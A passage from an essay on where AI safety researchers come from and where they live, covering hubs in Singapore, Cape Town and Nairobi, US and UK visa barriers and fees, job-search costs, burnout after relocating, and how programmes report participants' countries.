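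The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began in a similar way in early 2025, with a shared office and events. At its launch party, it introduced members who worked for organisations based elsewhere, including FAR.AI and Apart Research. SASH has since become a research organisation. It grew from 1.2 to 10 full-time-equivalent staff between December 2025 and September 2026 and expected to reach 20 within months, according to its job advertisement *Head of Operations*. It was preparing to move into a permanent office for up to 40 people.

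Employers and researchers have since come to Singapore. In July 2026 FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States there, which it plans to use as its base in Asia (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*). SASH's first residential fellowship ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. It paid fellows 5,000 Singapore dollars a month plus housing and travel, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open*, and some of the mentors came from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities. Singapore now brings people in as well as sending them out, though the fellowship ended too recently for anyone to know how many will stay.

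SASH is also expanding towards London. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, lives mainly there, and in April 2025 he was dividing his time between SASH and an AI governance group at Oxford (SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025)). By September 2026 SASH was registering a British charity and considering an office in a London building that already housed other AI safety organisations. It says alumni of its programmes work in government, leading AI companies and other safety organisations, but doesn't say in which countries.

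In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa explicitly aims to attract people from abroad. A crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, describes the city as a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs, including for researchers who can't get visas to work there. The three-month fellowship cost about $20,500 per person for the stipend, housing, staff and overheads, only slightly more than the MATS stipend alone.

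The first fellowship ended in April 2026 with 10 fellows from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, China and Brazil. The programme accepted about 1% of applicants, and its mentors came from institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The organisers had hoped for 12 to 15 fellows, because a smaller cohort gives each fellow fewer useful contacts.

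AI Safety South Africa's founder had earlier helped at least 10 people make career decisions that took them into AI safety. One became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and another a MATS fellow. Both organisations have offices in a hub, but the MATS fellow may well have gone home afterwards. The University of Cape Town is a more likely source of people who stay, since a doctorate keeps someone in the city for several years. The university and a research centre on AI governance launched an African hub for AI safety on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The African Hub on AI Safety's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

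ILINA, a research programme in Nairobi for young Africans, is the oldest of the four. It had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years when it published its 2024 call for applications, and alumni had gone on to the GovAI research fellowship in Britain and other programmes. In a later funding request on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers said they had helped talented Africans join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations. They wanted to raise the stipend from $3,500 in 2024 to $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, which would give fellows one less reason to leave.

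People who leave a place can still build something there, as ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has done. He took his first law degree in Nairobi and a master's at Harvard, and became a doctoral student at Cambridge in England, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The newer centres also share people. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* describes a junior scholar at ILINA who is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town. An ambitious researcher in Nairobi therefore has somewhere to go besides London, although Nairobi could lose people to Cape Town too.

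A local programme can also run out of capacity without anyone emigrating. AI Safety East Africa trained 40 people from six countries in four cohorts, and 22 finished. It then couldn't continue promising projects, and it asked for money partly to prevent burnout among its volunteers (Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa*). For a group like this, paying one salary might help more than persuading members not to move.

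### Staying in touch online

If Ruta moved from Kaunas to Berkeley, she could still answer questions in the same Discord channel. A member in Nairobi might not notice that she had moved, but her students in Kaunas would. Whether online contact can make up for her absence there depends on how she uses it.

The Indian study gives some reason to doubt that emigrants who keep in touch with home also pass on much knowledge. Emigrants in the United States kept close ties with India. In one survey, 94% looked at Indian websites several times a week and 53% visited India at least once every two years. But their advantage in passing on technical knowledge was small, and it seems to have come largely through employers. Inventors in India were much more likely to cite emigrants who worked for the same multinational in another country. After allowing for this, the economists could no longer be sure that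 other emigrants had any advantage.

Identifying emigrants by surname may have underestimated the effect of personal ties, because most of those people had never worked with the inventors citing them. Prato's 16% gain came from people who had already invented something together. For AI safety, this suggests that working on a project together helps more than belonging to the same server. If Ruta joined a remote programme as a mentor and supervised two Kaunas students for two hours a week, they might learn more from her than they had while she was teaching full-time. They would learn very little if she only read the server's messages.

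Local centres have tools that could help people who leave stay involved. Trajectory Labs' *Toronto AI Aligners* shows that the organisation streams some of its talks for people who can't attend. AI Safety South Africa runs a WhatsApp discussion group with a short application form, and ILINA has offered its seminar online as well as in Nairobi. The organisers set these up mainly to reach people who live nearby or elsewhere in Africa, not people who have left. None of them reports how many former residents take part.

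The leaver's new employer may matter more than the software, as when Stability AI hired the image-generation volunteers from EleutherAI's server. Prato's model assumes that knowledge crosses borders freely, but according to the summary of her work, this may not hold in sectors with security restrictions. Much of the research inside AI companies is confidential for commercial or security reasons. If Ruta joined an open research nonprofit in Berkeley, she could keep writing code with her students in Kaunas. At an AI company, she might only be able to discuss work the company had already published.

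## Who is able to move, and what this means for geographic diversity

In every example so far, Ruta could leave Kaunas if she chose to. A real researcher in her position would also need a visa, some savings, and a family able to come with her or manage without her. If she lacked one of these, the alternative to remote research might be no AI safety research at all, however productive she might have been in Berkeley.

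### Fellowships and US entry bans

MATS brings foreign fellows to Berkeley on the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors such as researchers and students. MATS lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week instead of 40, but not on a J-1. Such a candidate in São Paulo who looks after a child for half of each week could therefore join part-time from home but not in Berkeley.

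Some J-1 visa holders must spend two years in their home country after their fellowship before they can get permanent residence or an H-1B, the main American work visa. According to the State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List*, this applies to people whose field is on a list of skills their country needs, and to people whose visit was paid for by the US government or their own. MATS describes its stipends as private grants, so the skills list is the condition most likely to affect its fellows. If two fellows finished in April 2027 with the same job offer, one might have to wait until 2029 to accept it unless she got a waiver.

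Some people can't move to the US at all because of their nationality. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* lists 39 countries under US entry bans in November 2026. The bans have no end date. For 19 countries, including Iran and Sudan, they cover both permanent immigrants and temporary visitors. For the other 20, including Nigeria, Tanzania and Venezuela, they cover permanent immigrants and people on visitor, student or exchange visas. Turkmenistan is an exception in the second group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026*.

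The partial bans don't cover the H-1B, so a Nigerian engineer could in principle take a job in Berkeley. But she couldn't do the fellowship that might lead to one, or fly in on a business visa for a trial week. A remote project with a well-known mentor may be her best chance of impressing an American employer.

In July 2026 the US government issued a rule that would have further limited doctoral students by capping stays on student and exchange visas at four years, with extensions only by approval (Milliken, 2026, *Policy primer*). It would also have stopped foreign graduate students from changing programmes, for example from a doctorate in physics to one in machine learning. A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect (Washington State University, *Temporary Injunction on Duration of Status for International Students*). The old rules still apply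 while the case continues.

### The H-1B fee

A foreign researcher who wants to stay in the US for a permanent job usually needs an H-1B visa. An employer has to sponsor it, and the worker needs specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts three years, with a possible three-year extension, and Congress caps the main allocation at 65,000 visas a year, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026).

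On 19 September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions. It first seemed to cover every petition, but guidance in October limited it to workers outside the United States. Hiring Ruta from Kaunas would have cost a Berkeley employer $100,000 more than hiring her at the end of a fellowship in Berkeley. While it applied, the fee gave employers a strong reason to prefer foreigners who had already moved to the United States.

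A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, and an appeals court refused to reinstate it in July. In September the president extended it for another year. Twelve days later another federal judge barred the government from enforcing it without first consulting the public, according to the Justice Action Center, a legal nonprofit. The government has suspended the fee while the cases continue, according to AIP.

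It has also proposed a replacement, a draft rule from August 2026 that would charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual cap, including petitions for people already in the country. That is close to a year's pay at the bottom of the range EleutherAI has advertised for full-time researchers. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so a safety nonprofit that qualified could avoid the fee, while a company like Anthropic would have to pay it. AIP expects lawsuits against this rule too.

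Someone who applied to MATS in August 2026, hoping for an American job afterwards, saw the government propose a new fee, extend the old one and lose a court case over it, all by the end of September. This uncertainty may put people off even when the courts block each new rule. Milliken reports that foreign enrolment at American universities fell over the previous year, and attributes much of the fall to uncertainty about immigration policy. No comparable figures exist for AI safety fellowships.

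### London as the fallback

MATS offers fellows who can't get a US visa a place in its London office, but it doesn't help them get a British visa. Ruta would need one, because EU citizens lost the right to work in the UK when Britain left the EU.

Her best option might be the Global Talent visa. The British government's guide *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* lists AI as an eligible field. Applicants don't need a job offer, but Tech Nation, a British organisation, has to endorse them as leaders or potential leaders. Potential leaders usually have less than five years' experience in technology. People with the visa can work for an employer or for themselves and change jobs freely, which would suit a researcher who lives on short grants.

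Getting the visa in time for a fellowship is difficult. Tech Nation usually decides on an endorsement within 5 to 8 weeks, and a visa decision for someone outside Britain usually takes up to three more, so the process can take 8 to 11 weeks. MATS planned to send its winter 2027 offers in early to mid-November for a programme starting on 19 January, which leaves 9 to 11 weeks. A fellow who applied for the British visa only after an American refusal would probably miss the start. But the visa requires no job offer, so Ruta could seek an endorsement before MATS decided.

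She would pay £766 for the application and usually £1,035 a year towards the health service, so a one-year visa would cost £1,801 and a five-year visa £5,941. If her partner came too, the five-year total would be £11,882, not counting any children. She would have to pay most of this before earning anything in London, where rent is far higher than in Kaunas.

A second version of the visa is for researchers and academics. According to another official guide, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*, people with an eligible research job, an individual fellowship or an approved grant usually get an endorsement decision within two weeks. Others can apply through peer review, which usually takes five weeks. In August 2026 the government let more than 100 research businesses, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, host people on this visa (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies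 added to Global Talent visa host list*). Those are large companies, unlike most AI safety employers.

A couple deciding whether to settle permanently in Britain faces more uncertainty. Under the current system, a partner generally qualifies for permanent residence by the same route as the main visa holder. In November 2025 the government suggested judging partners separately, "according to their own attributes and circumstances". A year later it softened parts of its plans, but the effect on researchers was still not fully clear, according to *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026). Ruta might qualify after three or five years without knowing when her partner would. The government's migration advisers published a review of the Global Talent visa on 17 November 2026, so the visa's rules may change again.

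### The cost of trying to get in

Even people who could get a visa may not be able to afford a job search. One set of interviews included 18 experienced professionals, who described trying to enter AI safety, and seven people who hire or place staff. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law and government. Thirteen people called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

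At least three interviewees had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had received career transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. Three who could afford the change knew others who couldn't.

One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests, several interviews and a work trial. Another interviewee pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days are hard for candidates who live far away, because they need time off, travel and sometimes a visa. If Ruta passed one such test in four, and each took her away for a week, she would miss about a month of teaching, on average, to get one offer. An employer could pay for her flights but couldn't easily make up for the lost time.

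Employers also looked for signs of involvement in the field, which outsiders often lack. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions about which events and programmes candidates had attended and whether they knew the field's vocabulary. A civil servant in Nairobi with 20 years' experience might fail on all three. An online course could teach her the vocabulary and give her a programme to list, so online communities may help experienced people from far away more than they help recent graduates near Berkeley. But three organisations said they found credentials from outside the field hard to judge, and a course wouldn't make hers easier to judge.

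Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, and people frustrated by their job search may have been the most likely to do so. The published results combine people who had found work with people who were still looking, and don't include the number who lived outside the hubs. The results are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many people those obstacles stop.

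### Life after the move

A participant in the Generator Residency, a programme at Constellation, wrote in August 2026 that the field measures how many people it brings in but pays less attention to what happens to them later. The writer had spent the summer there and seen a fair amount of burnout. People in the Bay Area scene can talk about AI safety over lunch, at evening events and at home with housemates who also work on AI. Some people find that they hate the city they moved to, or that the move doesn't suit their partner.

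One resident arrived with good contacts in the field and nearly certain about making a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they were already doing. Long hours seemed to be only part of the reason. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the surroundings made it harder. A programme that counted only who entered the field might still list this person as a success.

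The writer was mostly glad to have spent the summer at Constellation and saw advantages in working near colleagues. They were unsure how common the problems were, and planned to supervise a SPAR project that autumn, interviewing people in AI safety and, where possible, their families and old friends.

They also cited a survey of around 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents were self-selected, so people with these problems may have been more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 80, the true figure for burnout could easily be 11 points higher or lower. The writer also gave no comparison between people in hubs and people elsewhere, so the results can't show that moving makes burnout more likely, and a researcher working alone at home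 might be isolated instead.

Mid-career people lose the most when a move fails, since they may have sold a house, moved their children to a new school and asked a partner to leave a career.

### Origin and residence

Because moving is easier for some people than for others, a field can recruit from all over the world while its members still live in a few places. A remote programme can greatly increase diversity of origin (where researchers come from) while barely increasing diversity of residence (where they live now).

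Suppose the field has 100 researchers, of whom 30 come from outside the hub countries (the United States and Britain) and 20 live outside the hubs. A remote programme then adds 20 people from outside the hub countries, and 15 of them move to a hub. The share from outside the hub countries rises from 30% to 42%, but the share living outside the hubs rises only from 20% to 21%.

Visa rules would change these numbers. The last two rows of the table assume that 10 of the 15 can't get a visa.

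| | Researchers | From outside the hub countries | Living outside the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 100 | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
| 15 of the 20 newcomers move | 120 | 50 (42%) | 25 (21%) |
| 5 move, and the 10 without visas work from home | 120 | 50 (42%) | 35 (29%) |
| 5 move, and the 10 without visas leave the field | 110 | 40 (36%) | 25 (23%) |

If the 10 people who would have moved can work remotely, the visa barrier spreads the field out without shrinking it. If they can't, the percentage living outside the hubs still rises slightly, but only because the field has lost them. A higher percentage outside the hubs is therefore not always an improvement, and anyone tracking it should also report the totals.

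The two percentages also use different boundaries. A researcher who grew up and lives in Denver comes from a hub country but lives outside the hubs. A field made up entirely of Americans could have high diversity of residence if enough of them lived in places like Denver.

### Which arguments need people to stay

Some benefits of geographic diversity depend only on where people come from. Checking whether a model gives dangerous answers in Lithuanian requires someone fluent in Lithuanian, and Ruta could do it as well in Berkeley as in Kaunas. If the aim is to give talented people a fair chance wherever they were born, her getting a job in Berkeley is a success, even though it doesn't increase the diversity of where researchers live.

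Local policy knowledge is a harder case. Ruta's understanding of Lithuanian politics would be useful to an American organisation trying to predict how a small European country might react to a proposal. But a Lithuanian ministry would probably rather have an adviser who knew its current officials and could come to a meeting the next morning. After Ruta had spent five years in Berkeley, her knowledge would be out of date and many of her contacts would have changed jobs. Influencing governments outside the hub countries therefore mostly depends on some people staying, or going back.

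Teaching students in Kaunas and keeping a local group going require someone to be there. Having researchers in several countries also protects the field against decisions by one government. If American visa rules or funding suddenly changed, researchers already working in other countries could continue while colleagues in Berkeley looked for somewhere to go.

Different priorities are the benefit of geographic diversity that people find hardest to define. Someone who grew up in Lagos might worry more than a Californian about AI systems that fail in poorer countries, and might keep that concern after moving. But people also adapt to their surroundings. Within one summer, the Generator participant changed their ideas about which careers seemed reasonable, and a colleague picked up the gestures and speech of people around him.

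Programmes may also narrow the range of priorities before anybody moves. MATS mentors have a modest preference for applicants who rank AI risks much as MATS does. This may simply reward people who understand the field, but it also means that a fellow from Lagos is likely to arrive with fairly conventional priorities.

MATS could test how much moving affects people's views by asking former fellows to rank the same risks again two years later. If those who moved to hubs had come closer to MATS's ranking than those who went home, that would be some evidence that a field needs people living in different places to keep its range of views.

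### What programmes publish about countries

SPAR, EleutherAI, ARENA and the Cape Town fellowship all report how many countries their participants come from, or list some of them. But participants can be spread very unevenly across those countries. SPAR's 309 mentees in autumn 2025 lived in 55 countries, which could mean that 255 lived in the United States and one in each of the other 54, or that no country had more than six. SPAR doesn't seem to have published the number of mentees in each country.

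SPAR also appears to have counted mentees by where they lived during the programme, which isn't always where they came from. An Indian doctoral student in London would add to diversity of origin but not to diversity of residence. MATS accepts American and foreign applicants but doesn't seem to have published its fellows' nationalities, or how many people turned down a place because of visa problems. Remote fellows in its spring 2024 extension often gave visas as a reason for not being in an office, but MATS didn't say which countries they came from.

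Even complete records of participants would leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Researchers could use the entry bans to estimate how many such people there are. Nigeria came under a ban on 1 January 2026, but Ghana and Kenya did not. If Nigerian applications to MATS fell after that date while those from Ghana and Kenya kept rising, the ban would be the likely cause. If Nigerian applications to SPAR rose over the same period, some people put off by the ban had probably turned to remote research instead. Both programmes would need to have recorded where their applicants came from, and the numbers from any one country may be too small for a clear result.
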